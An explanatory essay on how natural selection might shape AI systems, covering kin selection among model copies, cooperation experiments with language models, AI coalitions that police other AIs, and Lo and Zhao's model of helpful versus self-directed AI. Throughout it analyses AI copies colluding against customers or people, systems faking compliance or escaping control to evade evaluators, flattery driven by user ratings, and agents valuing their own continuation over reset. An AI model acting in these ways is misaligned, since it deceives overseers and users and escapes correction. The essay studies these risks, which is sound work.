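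It is also unclear what a reward-seeker does once nobody is grading it. Mallen and Shlegeris think it might act as though it could still be in training, and it would be if the company kept updating it on its work for customers. Its behaviour would then depend on what those updates reward, including the flattery that users' ratings can favour. Mallen and Shlegeris also leave out the possibility that a capable model might think about its own motives and revise them, which *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes as the most important omission from their account.

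## Would copies of one AI cooperate like insects in a colony?

Companies run many copies of a released model at once, so the motives that training selects also affect how the copies treat one another. Kin selection helps explain why worker ants raise the queen's young instead of their own. Copies of an AI model are more alike than any two ants, but the biology supports expecting them to cooperate even better than ants only if they work in separate groups that compete with different models.

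### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative. By his rule, a gene for helping spreads if

rb > c

Here c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring. Their relatedness, r, is how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to share the helper's gene. Full siblings have an r of 1/2, so a gene that makes an animal give up one offspring spreads if a sibling gains more than two. A first cousin, with an r of 1/8, must gain more than eight. For identical copies r can be as high as 1, and then a gene for helping spreads if the recipient gains more offspring than the helper loses.

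*The inclusive fitness controversy* points out that the most general version of the rule holds for every case of natural selection, even when r is zero, so biologists dispute how much it explains. To really test the rule, researchers have to set the costs and benefits in advance, which is almost impossible with animals.

### Robots that share food

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated groups of eight small robots that pushed food items to a white wall. A robot could keep the reward for an item or split it equally among the other seven. The 33 connection strengths in its neural network determined how it moved and whether it shared. Robots that earned more rewards were more likely to pass these strengths on, with some mixing and mutation.

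The researchers controlled relatedness by putting clones in the same group. For example, in a group of seven clones and one outsider, two robots picked at random are clones three quarters of the time, so r is about 0.75. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and let 20 populations evolve for 500 generations under each combination.

Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever r was smaller. When the two were equal, the average level of sharing stayed near its starting value of one half, though individual populations drifted up or down. The robots couldn't recognise clones or remember past encounters, and their networks were far too simple for them to understand what they were doing. So artificial agents can evolve to make sacrifices for their copies without intending to.

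### Shulman's superorganisms

A year earlier, Carl Shulman made a similar prediction about copied human minds in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). He considers software that imitates a particular person's brain closely enough to do that person's job. He expects competition to favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

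Copies would be much more productive if they were willing to be deleted. An employer could save a worker's mind at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short job and delete it afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase output several times over. A superorganism could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best student and delete the rest. It could test one copy's loyalty exhaustively, then replace all working copies with fresh copies of it before experience changed their values.

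Copies that cared about their own survival would try to escape this treatment, but Shulman expects some people's copies to accept it. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other copies might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers risk death for their country.

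Market competition would then push out the self-concerned copies. Suppose a self-concerned copy earns $1.00 an hour and a member of a superorganism earns $1.10. The superorganism can profitably add copies until renting a computer costs nearly $1.10 an hour, and then the self-concerned copies can't afford to run. Shulman also imagines a war in which the attacker loses 90% of its population. A superorganism would need only about 3.3 doublings to recover, and he thinks an economy of copied minds might double every few weeks.

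Current AI models already provide some of these advantages without any sacrifice. A chatbot typically starts each conversation from the same saved weights, and the company can end the conversation without its consent. Shulman's argument becomes more relevant if agents keep long memories and start to value their own continuation, because companies would then gain by choosing agents that don't mind being reset. Even then, the copies would be loyal to whatever the saved version was loyal to, and Shulman notes that they could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship.

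### When are copies related?

Two copies of a model are identical, but that doesn't settle their relatedness in Hamilton's sense. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives a common formula for it:

R = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄)

Q is the probability that the helper and the recipient carry the same version of a gene, and Q̄ is the probability that two random members of the population do. The answer for AI depends on how people deploy the copies:

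- If every agent in the world is the same copy, Q and Q̄ are both 1, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. There is no variation, so kin selection has nothing to act on.
- If 90% of agents are copies of one model and agents meet at random, R is zero. An agent's partner is probably a copy, but so is anyone else it might have helped.
- If there are several different models and each company runs only one of them, agents that help their colleagues always help copies, and R is 1.

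Only the last case resembles the experiments by Waibel and colleagues, in which cloned robots in one group competed with different robots in other groups. This case may be common, since companies often build a team of agents from a single model. If copies cooperate in the other two cases, something else must explain it, most obviously how developers trained them.

Hamilton's rule also requires the benefit, b, to be measured in offspring, which for an AI means copies that people or other systems decide to run. An agent that helps another copy finish a report helps their shared design spread only if the report leads someone to run more copies.

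Copies may also work for people with opposed interests. A reader's comment on *The artificial self*, a LessWrong post, contrasts a team of coding agents, which share a task, with a shopping agent dealing with a swarm of sales bots. If the shopping agent and the bots run the same model, either side's success could spread the same weights, so selection might favour collusion against the customer. Whether collusion spreads depends on how often customers notice that their agent pays too much, because those who notice will switch to another model.

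### Cooperating with someone who thinks like you

Copies could also cooperate because of reasoning rather than evolution. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both do better if both cooperated than if both defected, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But a player who knows that its partner will make the same choice may conclude that it should cooperate. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning, sometimes called superrationality, is sound.

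Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues told nine language models how similar their partner was to them, from 0 to 100% (*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, 2026). When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never above that level.

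The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the common good. Suppose cooperating lowers your payoff by c and raises your partner's by b, and your partner will copy your switch from defecting to cooperating with probability q. Switching then raises your expected payoff if qb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with similarity in place of relatedness. But a similarity score can be wrong or meaningless, and Kundu and colleagues found that some models responded to scores that were random noise.

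By their standard, AIs are exact copies only if they have the same weights, surrounding software and instructions. The shopping agent and the sales bots wouldn't be exact copies, even if they shared a model.

Thinking alike can also be a handicap. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues had each of thirteen models play games with copies of itself. The copies could not communicate, but they were told that the other players ran the same model. Many models did well when both players needed to choose the same option. When the players needed to choose different options, several small open models did nearly as badly as possible because their copies kept making the same choice. The larger Gemini 3.5 Flash achieved the best joint result in five of seven kinds of game. Teams of open models mostly did worse than pairs, and the researchers did not test the two strongest models in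 teams because of the cost.

An ant colony depends on its members doing different jobs. Copies of an AI can also divide up work if someone assigns them roles or lets them talk to each other, but being identical doesn't help them do it.

### Reciprocity and group selection

Animals and people also cooperate without being related or alike. Direct reciprocity is the exchange of favours that Trivers described. In indirect reciprocity, I help you because you have helped others, which requires me to know your reputation. The simplest models of these mechanisms give conditions with the same form as Hamilton's rule:

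| Reason to help | What must be greater than c/b |
|---|---|
| Kinship | The relatedness of helper and recipient |
| Similar reasoning | The probability that the partner will make the same choice |
| Direct reciprocity | The probability of meeting the partner again |
| Indirect reciprocity | The probability of knowing the partner's reputation |

If a helper loses 1 unit and the recipient gains 3, for example, indirect reciprocity works if agents know one another's reputations more than a third of the time. It is still fragile, because while cheats are rare, agents that help everyone do as well as those that check reputations first. These indiscriminate helpers can therefore become common and let the cheats back in. Stable versions require agents to refuse help to those with bad reputations, and to think no worse of others who do the same.

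Group selection can favour helping when groups with more helpers grow faster. Suppose one group of 100 agents has 90 helpers and another group of 100 has 10. Every agent starts with a fitness of 1. Helping lowers an agent's own fitness by 0.1, and everyone in a group gains 0.5 multiplied by the group's share of helpers. Helpers do worse than non-helpers within each group, so their share falls from 90% to 89.3% in the first group and from 10% to 9.1% in the second. But the first group grows so much faster that helpers rise from 50% to 54.6% of all agents. If both groups had started with 50 helpers, the overall share would have fallen to 47.9%.

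This advantage lasts only while the groups remain different. Critics of group selection preferred to explain such cases by relatedness. In the example, two agents from the same group match 82% of the time, compared with 50% across the whole population, so R is 0.64. Since 0.64 × 0.5 is greater than 0.1, Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. Biologists still argue about which description is better, and the subtitle of *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* is a question about whether the controversy will ever end.

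### Would AIs side with one another?

Hendrycks expects all these mechanisms to lead AIs to cooperate with one another but not with people. People are more closely related to cows than to AIs, so AIs that favoured their kin would not favour people. People could repay an AI's help only while they had something to offer, and he points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens. AI-only groups would outcompete groups that included people, unless the people contributed something. He adds that group selection encourages hostility to outsiders, as in chimpanzees, which help their own troop and attack others.

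Hendrycks states Hamilton's condition backwards, but his conclusion about people follows from the correct version. His claim that AIs would favour one another is weaker, because kin selection favours an AI's own lineage, and a rival lineage can be less related to it than a random member of the population. If two models are equally common and carry different versions of a trait, Q is 0 and Q̄ is 0.5, so the relatedness between them is −1. Selection could then favour harming the other lineage even when this lowers a model's own fitness. On this account, different AI companies' models would be rivals, like neighbouring ant colonies.

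The argument about reciprocity is stronger, but it applies only after people lose control of what AIs need. While people own the computers, they can offer an AI lineage more than another AI lineage can. Lo and Zhao model a related dependence, in which AIs may need people to restore them after a failure.

There is some evidence that current models favour AI over people. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues had language models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. The models tended to choose the AI-written text, and the researchers warned that AI agents could discriminate against humans in general.

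If this preference were a form of nepotism, each model should prefer its own writing to other models'. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the published version of the experiment, in which five models were both writers and judges. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77–95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. But models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than its general appeal would predict (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The experiment could have missed a small preference for a model's own writing, but probably not one of five points or more.

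So the models seem to favor similar prose. That can still harm people, because a buyer's AI agent might reject a good product whose description a person wrote. Sellers can avoid this by having an AI rewrite their descriptions, but that would put sellers who don't use AI at a disadvantage.

Models also give slightly more weight to the opinions of other AIs. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models went along with a majority 13.3% of the time when they knew nothing about its members, and 17.4% when the prompt divided the participants into AIs and humans and the majority were AIs. Most of this increase may come from being put in any group, since a minimal grouping raised conformity to 16.4%. Conformity also rose when the majority came from the model's own family, but the increase was not statistically significant.

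### Donor games

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used a donor game to test whether language models can develop indirect reciprocity. Each of twelve agents started with 10 units of a resource. In each round, half the agents could donate to a partner, who received twice the amount donated. No two agents met more than once, but donors saw how their partner had recently treated someone else. After twelve rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors'. The experiment ran for ten generations.

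All the agents in a run used the same model, yet the results varied widely. Agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, those running Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and those running GPT-4o gave less and less. Even the Claude agents succeeded in only three of five runs. In the three successful runs, the first generation donated at least 50% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two failures. These are older models, but the experiment shows that sharing the same weights doesn't guarantee cooperation.

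It is less clear that selection caused the changes. Claude may tend to write a more generous strategy whenever it revises one, and GPT-4o may tend to write a meaner one. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility themselves, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* includes random removals because of it.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gossip could replace a reliable record of past behaviour among agents told to maximise their own long-term gains. Without gossip, four reasoning models never donated. When recipients could post public comments about donors and the game had no fixed end, the same models donated between 69% and 100% of the time. When the game had a fixed end, refusing to donate was the best strategy for a selfish player, and the reasoning models mostly refused even with gossip.

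Agents also learned to stop helping a player that always kept everything for itself. Most models still did better than a pair of cheats who praised each other and spread lies about everyone else. So reputation can support cooperation among selfish AIs, but they behave more like traders than like worker ants, which feed the colony whether or not anyone tracks their behavior.

### Policing

Insect colonies don't rely on kinship alone either. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, but other workers eat most of them. A queen mates with many males, so most of her workers are half-sisters. If ten males father equal shares of the workers, a worker's relatedness averages 0.15 to another worker's son and 0.25 to the queen's son. A worker that eats other workers' eggs therefore leaves more room for the queen's sons, which are more closely related to her.

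Unlike bees, identical copies of an AI would have no conflict over which of them multiplies. That might make a lineage more united than a beehive, but it also means kinship gives the copies no reason to police one another, least of all for people's benefit.

Hendrycks looks to human societies for a better model. He draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early humans escaped rule by the strongest male because weaker people banded together against bullies. Weapons helped, since they let a weak person defeat a strong one. Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AIs that, with help from people, would restrain any AI that tries to seize power.

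He acknowledges that the coalition would be useless against an AI more powerful than all the others combined, and catastrophic if its members colluded against people. He suggests preventing collusion by making AIs depend on human wellbeing to function, but he expects selection to erode this dependence because AIs would be more efficient without it.

Current models don't yet seem to police each other dependably. Vallinder and Hughes let donors spend their own resources to take resources away from others, and Gemini agents did so in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), contributions to a common pool fell furthest among the models that spent most on punishment. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026), by contrast, finds that current models tend to be too forgiving to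 prevent exploitation. It also finds that stable cooperation in groups requires members to stop helping as soon as one of them has a bad reputation.

A coalition of different models would probably be safer than a coalition of copies. Suppose a given model has a 20% chance of colluding with the systems it is supposed to watch. The chance that all five models in a coalition collude is still 20% if they are copies that all decide alike, but about 0.03% if they are different models that decide independently. Real models would fall somewhere in between, because they learn from much of the same data. Kundu and colleagues found that models tend to judge one another's reasoning to be very similar to their own, and cooperate more consistently when they see this similarity.

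Shulman suggested a version of this for superorganisms that don't trust each other. Each superorganism would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, and every team member would have its own way to raise the alarm. Messages would be short and public to make secret codes harder to use, and the teams would regularly return to saved states so that their values couldn't drift. To protect humans as well, each team would need at least one member loyal to them, and its alarm would have to reach someone who could still shut the other systems down.

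## Could dependence on humans make selection favour helpful AI?

Shulman's inspection teams protect people only while someone can still shut the other systems down. Butler suggested a different protection in 1863, in a passage that Lo and Zhao quote at the head of their paper. He conjectured that because machines will need us, "it is reasonable to suppose that the machines will treat us kindly".

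In biology, a mutualism is a relationship between two species that benefits both. Bees, for example, get nectar from flowers and pollinate them. People and AI now have a similar relationship, since people supply the computers and electricity and AI does work for people.

Dependence alone doesn't make a partner helpful. A tapeworm can't live without a host, but it still harms it. Some mutualisms last because one partner favours the individuals that benefit it most. Soybean roots house bacteria that provide the plant with nitrogen, and the plant supplies less oxygen to bacteria that provide little. Lo and Zhao use their model to work out when people could keep AI helpful in a similar way.

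### Why mutual benefit is not enough

The individuals in the model are AI instances. Each instance is a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a reference model. Instances that inherit the same policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year.

In each generation, an instance is either self-directed or helpful. A self-directed instance spends all its earnings on making more instances. A helpful one spends a fraction c of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health work. Each lineage passes on a trait f, the share of its instances that help. Lo and Zhao call helpful instances "aligned", but the word refers only to an instance's behaviour, not its goals.

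Suppose helping costs 5% of an instance's earnings. The people it helps become richer and buy 10% more computers, which they share equally among all lineages. A fully helpful lineage then multiplies by 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045 in each generation, and a self-directed one by 1.10. As with the sentinel birds, the helpful lineage grows faster than it would if nobody helped, but more slowly than the self-directed one. If the two start at the same size, the helpful one is only about 8% as large as the other after 50 generations.

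For helpfulness to spread, people have to treat helpful instances better than the rest. In the model, people support a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. This targeting accuracy, s, is 1 if people never make a mistake and 1/2 if they can't tell the two apart. The difference between the two probabilities is

r = s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

If people reward the AI instances they support with a fraction B of ordinary earnings, helping raises an instance's average earnings by rB, where r measures how accurately people target rewards at helpful instances. If helping costs a fraction c of ordinary earnings, selection favours helping in every instance when rB is at least c. This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, in which r measures relatedness. When helping costs 5%, a reward of about 5.6% is enough if people target rewards with 95% accuracy. At 60%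 accuracy the reward has to be 25%, and at 50% no reward is enough.

Cowen argues that people will copy the AIs they like. This would favour helpful AI only if what people reward is closely related to what helps them. Thumbs-up ratings were a poorly targeted reward in this sense, because they encouraged GPT-4o to flatter its users.

### Helping as insurance

Lo and Zhao's main result is that selection can favour some helpfulness even if people do not regularly reward it. The instances of a lineage share weights, data and infrastructure, so one failure can disable all of them. In the model, such a failure occurs in each generation with probability p. People then restore mainly the helpful instances, and any they do not restore disappear. Helping is therefore a slight disadvantage in ordinary times but makes an instance more likely to be restored after a failure.

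As in Brennan and colleagues' model of rule-keeping, a lineage can do best by mixing the two behaviours. Suppose p is 2%, c is 5%, people target perfectly, and AI can't repair itself. There is then one shock every 50 generations on average. The comparison below assumes that the lineages start at the same size, the shock comes in the 50th generation, and each restored instance leaves one copy. Sizes are relative to a self-directed lineage just before the shock, which has a size of 1.

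| Share of instances that help | Size before the shock | Size after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The self-directed lineage is far ahead until the shock wipes it out. The fully helpful lineage loses nothing in the shock but gives up too much growth for that protection. A lineage with 40% helpful instances does best.

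With less accurate targeting and some capacity for self-repair, the share that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)a/r

Here a is the number of copies an instance can count on from its own lineage's repairs, divided by the number it gets if people restore it. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts the protection that self-directed instances get because people make mistakes, and the third subtracts the protection that a lineage provides for itself. If the formula gives a negative number, selection favours no helpfulness.

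For the same p and c:

- With perfect targeting and no self-repair, f* is 0.02/0.05, or 40%.
- If targeting accuracy is 95%, it falls to about 35%.
- If AI can also repair itself with a fifth of people's capacity, it falls to about 13%.
- Once self-repair exceeds about 32% of people's capacity, it is zero.

Dependence on humans is therefore not enough for Butler's conjecture to hold. At the 32% threshold, people can still restore about three times as many copies as AI can restore by itself, but helping no longer gives AI a selective advantage. Poor targeting has the same effect. In this example, selection favours zero helpfulness if targeting is less than about 78% accurate, even when AI can't repair itself at all.

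### Would people restore the helpful systems?

The insurance helps only in a shock, and nobody knows how common shocks will be. Lo and Zhao say they have no record of comparable failures from which to estimate p, the probability of a shock in each generation. If p is 2%, a shock would occur every 12 to 50 years on average, depending on how long a generation lasts, and AI could change beyond recognition before the first one.

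People would probably also fail to restore the right systems. If a company's model fails today, the company restores it because customers pay for it, whether or not it benefits the public. If every company does this, accuracy is close to 50% and the insurance is worthless. A government-ordered shutdown, which Lo and Zhao also count as a shock, might work better because regulators could allow only the systems they judged beneficial to return.

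The model also assumes that instances choose independently, so that 40% of them can help while 60% don't. But copies of one model often make the same choice, as they did in several of Sinishaw and colleagues' games. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider a lineage whose instances all act alike in each generation. It can't spread its risks, so selection favours either full helpfulness or none. In the example with 95% accuracy, the favoured share rises from 35% to 100% when there is no self-repair, but it drops to zero once self-repair exceeds about 3% of people's capacity, compared with 32% when instances choose independently.

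However, the model may underestimate the good that AI does. A self-directed instance has to earn its resources, and if it does so by doing useful work for paying customers, it benefits people even before it spends anything on helping them. This makes the distinction between helpful and self-directed AI less clear in practice than in the model.

### How the incentive to help can disappear

As AI becomes more capable, it may find a cheaper way to survive shocks than helping people. With 95% accuracy, an instance that gives up 5% of its earnings to help people can expect 0.9 more copies after a shock. Lo and Zhao find that if spending the same 5% on backup computers would bring more than 0.9 extra copies, selection favours the backups alone. Helpfulness then disappears abruptly rather than gradually. Storing a model's weights is already cheap, so whether AI reaches this point may depend mostly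 on who owns the computers that run them.

Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of copies, and AI's own repair capacity starts at 5% of people's. Selection then favours 29% helpfulness. If the AI population grows a little more than sixfold, each copy's share of human help becomes so small that the favoured level of helpfulness falls to zero. The loss is permanent only if AI can keep growing without people, because otherwise later shocks shrink the population and make human help valuable again. Growth also doesn't dilute help such as a software patch, which can repair a million copies as easily as one. Lo and Zhao use this more favourable assumption in another part of their paper.

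People may also stop checking which AI systems are beneficial before restoring them. Checking takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits equally, people who don't check do better than those who do. Suppose people who check are 95% accurate and everyone else restores systems indiscriminately. At least 61% of people would then have to check to reach the required 78% accuracy overall. If checking also brings a private benefit, there can be a tipping point, where checking spreads if enough people already do it and dies out otherwise.

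In the model, people inherit the habit of checking, and those who don't check have more descendants. Checking would take many human generations to decline this way, but people could give it up within a few years by copying one another. They could also solve the problem much faster than the model allows, since a government can hire inspectors and make everyone pay for them through taxes.

A separate calculation in the paper concerns people's ability to manage without AI, which they need to control it. People who keep this ability leave fewer descendants in ordinary times but more when AI fails. If they leave 30% fewer in ordinary times and AI fails in 10% of human generations, selection favours a third of people staying independent. If engineers halve the failure rate, that share halves to a sixth, and so does the strength of the penalties that people can impose. More reliable AI could therefore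 weaken human control. The size of the effect is hard to take literally, because the calculation assumes that people who rely on AI leave no descendants at all when it fails.

### Penalties and what happens after them

For now, people can also control AI directly by refusing to run copies of systems that behave badly. Lo and Zhao find that harsh penalties can backfire if evaluators make mistakes. In their example, evaluators misjudge 10% of systems in each direction. Complying costs a system 10% of its growth, faking compliance costs 15% and escaping control costs 20%. The table shows how fast each type grows relative to a self-directed system that faces no penalty:

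| Copies lost to a penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Selection favours compliant systems only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, systems do better by ignoring the rules. Above it, compliant systems lose so much to mistaken penalties that they grow more slowly than systems that fake compliance, as Ofria's programs did when they played dead in his tests.

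The upper limit disappears if the evaluators' error rate falls from 10% to 5%. Compliance then beats faking even if penalised systems lose all their copies, though only by 0.855 to 0.85. Faking would probably also take more resources against better evaluators, which the model leaves out. A regulator worried about fakers should therefore improve its tests before increasing penalties.

If people later lose control over copying, selection again favours whatever spreads best without penalties. Lo and Zhao simulated this in three settings, in which the helpful share of AIs would eventually fall to 20%, 38% or 48%. The share averaged at least 87% during the first human generation, and typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human ones, to come close to its final value. An AI population could therefore look safe for a lifetime after the incentives that made it safe had gone. Selection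 of this strength also seems slow in these simulations, so deliberate changes to AI systems would probably matter sooner.

### When some helpfulness is too little

Lo and Zhao add a human population to find out whether people survive. This population grows at its own rate, plus an amount for each helpful AI instance and minus an amount for each self-directed one. AI's influence increases as AI becomes more abundant relative to people.

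If there is no limit to this influence, and AI can outgrow people without their help, the share of instances that must be helpful for the human population to survive is the harm from a self-directed instance divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit from a helpful one. This share is 50% when the harm equals the benefit and 33% when the harm is half the benefit. The 13% in the earlier example is below both, so selection can maintain some helpfulness while the human population declines to nothing.

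If AI cannot repair itself, it can't wipe out the people it depends on. As people become fewer, they restore fewer copies of the AI after each shock, so the AI population shrinks and does less harm. Dependence then protects people even if the machines are not kind, a possibility Butler did not suggest. The protection is grim, because the human population might fall a long way before it recovered.

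If AI can do some of its own repair, the outcome can depend on luck. A growing human population can restore more AI copies, which makes helping people more worthwhile, and a shrinking population has the opposite effect. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting point but different random shocks. In 52% of them, helpfulness passed the required level within ten human generations, and the human population kept growing after that. Of the two runs they describe in detail, the one that went well for people had five shocks in the first human generation, while the one that went badly had only one. The early shocks helped people by holding back the growth of AI.

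Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of values for the main quantities, assuming no self-repair. Selection favoured enough helpfulness in 2.4% of them. When people also paid a regular reward of 5% of earnings to the systems they supported, the figure was 10.7%, and with a 20% reward it was 36.4%. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration, so these percentages aren't probabilities of survival. But the comparison suggests that regularly paying for good conduct is a more promising way to make selection favour helpful AI than pledging to rescue well-behaved systems after a rare disaster.

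### Major evolutionary transitions

Partners in a mutualism can separate, which is why growing autonomy undermines Butler's reason for kindness. But a few partnerships in the history of life became permanent. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight "major transitions" in evolution. In most of them, things that had reproduced independently could then reproduce only as parts of something larger. Genes joined to form chromosomes, and single cells gave rise to bodies. The complex cells of animals and plants come from a merger of two microbes, one of which became the mitochondria that supply the cell with energy.

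*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes that critics found the list inconsistent. For example, it included human language, although people did not lose the ability to reproduce separately when they began to talk. Biologists have since focused on cases where new individuals form from old ones. *Evolutionary Connectionism* explains that the loss of independent reproduction matters because it suppresses differences in fitness among the parts, which lets selection act on the whole.

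If people and AI became a single unit in this sense, neither could gain by abandoning the other. In the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research announcement, Szathmáry warned of a different transition, in which evolvable AI replaces or dominates people.

### Rainey's conditions for a human–AI unit

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey thinks a union between humans and AI is feasible. His paper *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023) describes an experiment on bacteria that glowed red or green. Researchers grew mixed communities of the two in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. Green bacteria grew faster, and when the researchers chose which communities to keep at random, only green bacteria remained after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even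 mixture, which looked yellow, the mixtures survived.

The two kinds of bacteria could not reproduce as a pair on their own, so the researchers used wells to reproduce them together. Rainey calls such outside support ecological scaffolding. He expects further selection to favour bacteria that maintain the mixture by themselves, until they no longer need the scaffold. A theoretical model supports this, but the experiment had not yet shown it.

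For people and AI, the scaffold could be a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device that learns from its owner, and requiring parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Person-device pairs would then differ, leave different numbers of offspring and pass on their characteristics, meeting Lewontin's conditions. Rainey expects selection to make people more and more dependent on their devices, until the law is unnecessary. He worries that a state or religious group could use the copied software to steer people's behaviour.

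People also hand down hammers, but they don't expect to merge with them. Rainey argues that AI is different because it can learn from its owner and respond, so people and AI could adapt to each other quickly.

That is a real difference, but inheritance still wouldn't work well enough. Suppose a tenth of families have an assistant that leads them to have 10% more children than others. Through inheritance alone, the assistant becomes more common only if at least 92% of those children keep it. Even if all of them do, it would take about 23 human generations, or roughly 600 years, to reach half the population. By Lo and Zhao's estimate, AI goes through 25 to 120 generations in each human one, so a child would inherit software long out of date. The bacteria also lived in separate wells, whereas a company can update everybody's assistant on the same day, erasing the differences between families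 that selection would need. Rainey's law would have to prevent such updates, which would also prevent most of what people like about new technology.

### Rainey and Hochberg's proposal

In 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, proposed a union of humans and AI that doesn't rely on inherited devices. MindBlog's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) reprints the opening of their article, in which they imagine an AI system spread throughout society that doesn't reproduce but keeps learning from people and influencing them. In time, AI might handle information and coordination for the union, while people provide energy and reproduction.

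The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) presents several developments as early signs. AI already influences whom people meet, which jobs they get and what education they can have, and people increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. These are signs that AI affects human lives, and perhaps how many children people have, but they are not evidence that selection acts on people and AI as a unit. For that, such units would have to leave offspring of their own.

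Hochberg says that a merger would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many earlier transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more stable forms of life. But a more stable whole does not necessarily benefit the parts that lose autonomy. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), the two biologists find it hard to predict whether such a change would be adaptive, and they want people to steer it to preserve human agency.

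### Does it matter that AI began as a product?

The microbes that merged into complex cells had previously lived independently, whereas AI was built by people and looks more like a tool than a partner. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers this objection and concludes that AI's origin as a "subordinate product" could make a transition hard to notice but wouldn't prevent one.

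His best example of a new lineage arising within an old one is transmissible cancer. Some tumours in dogs and Tasmanian devils began as ordinary body cells and now spread from animal to animal. They show that something a body produces can become an evolving population of its own, though these became parasites rather than partners. Language is a more benign precedent, since every child acquires it and no society could manage without it. But, as Rainey points out in an earlier draft, language has no evolutionary interests apart from those of its speakers.

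Rainey describes three ways in which AI might go further:

- AI persists and shapes human evolution without reproducing, as in the 2025 proposal.
- AI systems reproduce and evolve by themselves, then form partnerships with people.
- Children inherit AI from their parents, as in the 2023 proposal.

Rainey now says that the first of these mostly falls short of a true transition, because the combination of people and AI has no offspring. This is a considerable retreat from what he suggested with Hochberg. The second would need ways to manage conflict, such as sanctions or a choice of partners, so it faces the difficulties that Lo and Zhao found with targeting and autonomy. He considers the third the clearest candidate, despite the practical problems with inheriting software.

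Rainey briefly mentions a case that may be more plausible. Companies vary and compete, but they don't usually produce new companies that closely resemble them. If an AI system contained all of a company's routines, knowledge and methods of decision-making, the owners could copy the system to a new place and recruit new people to work with it. The new company would resemble its parent, and market competition could select among such companies within years instead of centuries. Rainey expects these companies to choose, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. But the workers could still resign and raise families outside the company, so this would not be a complete transition either.

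The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey is explaining how a merger could be recognised, not predicting one. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) adds that a human–AI unit could count as an individual in evolution without having a single mind.

If a merger did happen, people would not necessarily be in charge just because they invented AI. In the merger that produced complex cells, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondria, which lost most of their genes. Rainey thinks people could end up in the position of the mitochondria. Most complex cells maintain their mitochondria because they can't live without them, so Butler was right that being needed offers some protection. But people in that position could be secure and still have very little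 say in how they live.

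## What changes when AI systems design their successors?

Rainey's companies would copy their AI systems more or less intact. AI systems now help design the next generation, and if they take over that work, a successor may have little in common with its parent.

The mathematical theory of natural selection mostly assumes that mutations are random, small and roughly reversible. A DNA letter that changes can later change back, so a population tends to settle into a balance between selection and mutation. A program that writes its successor can change the whole design at once, makes each change for a reason and may never return to an earlier one.

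Random changes on that scale would almost never work, so a designer has to choose its changes deliberately. Harris calculates that the number of programs that fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all of these programs would crash or run forever without doing anything.

### Fisher's theorem

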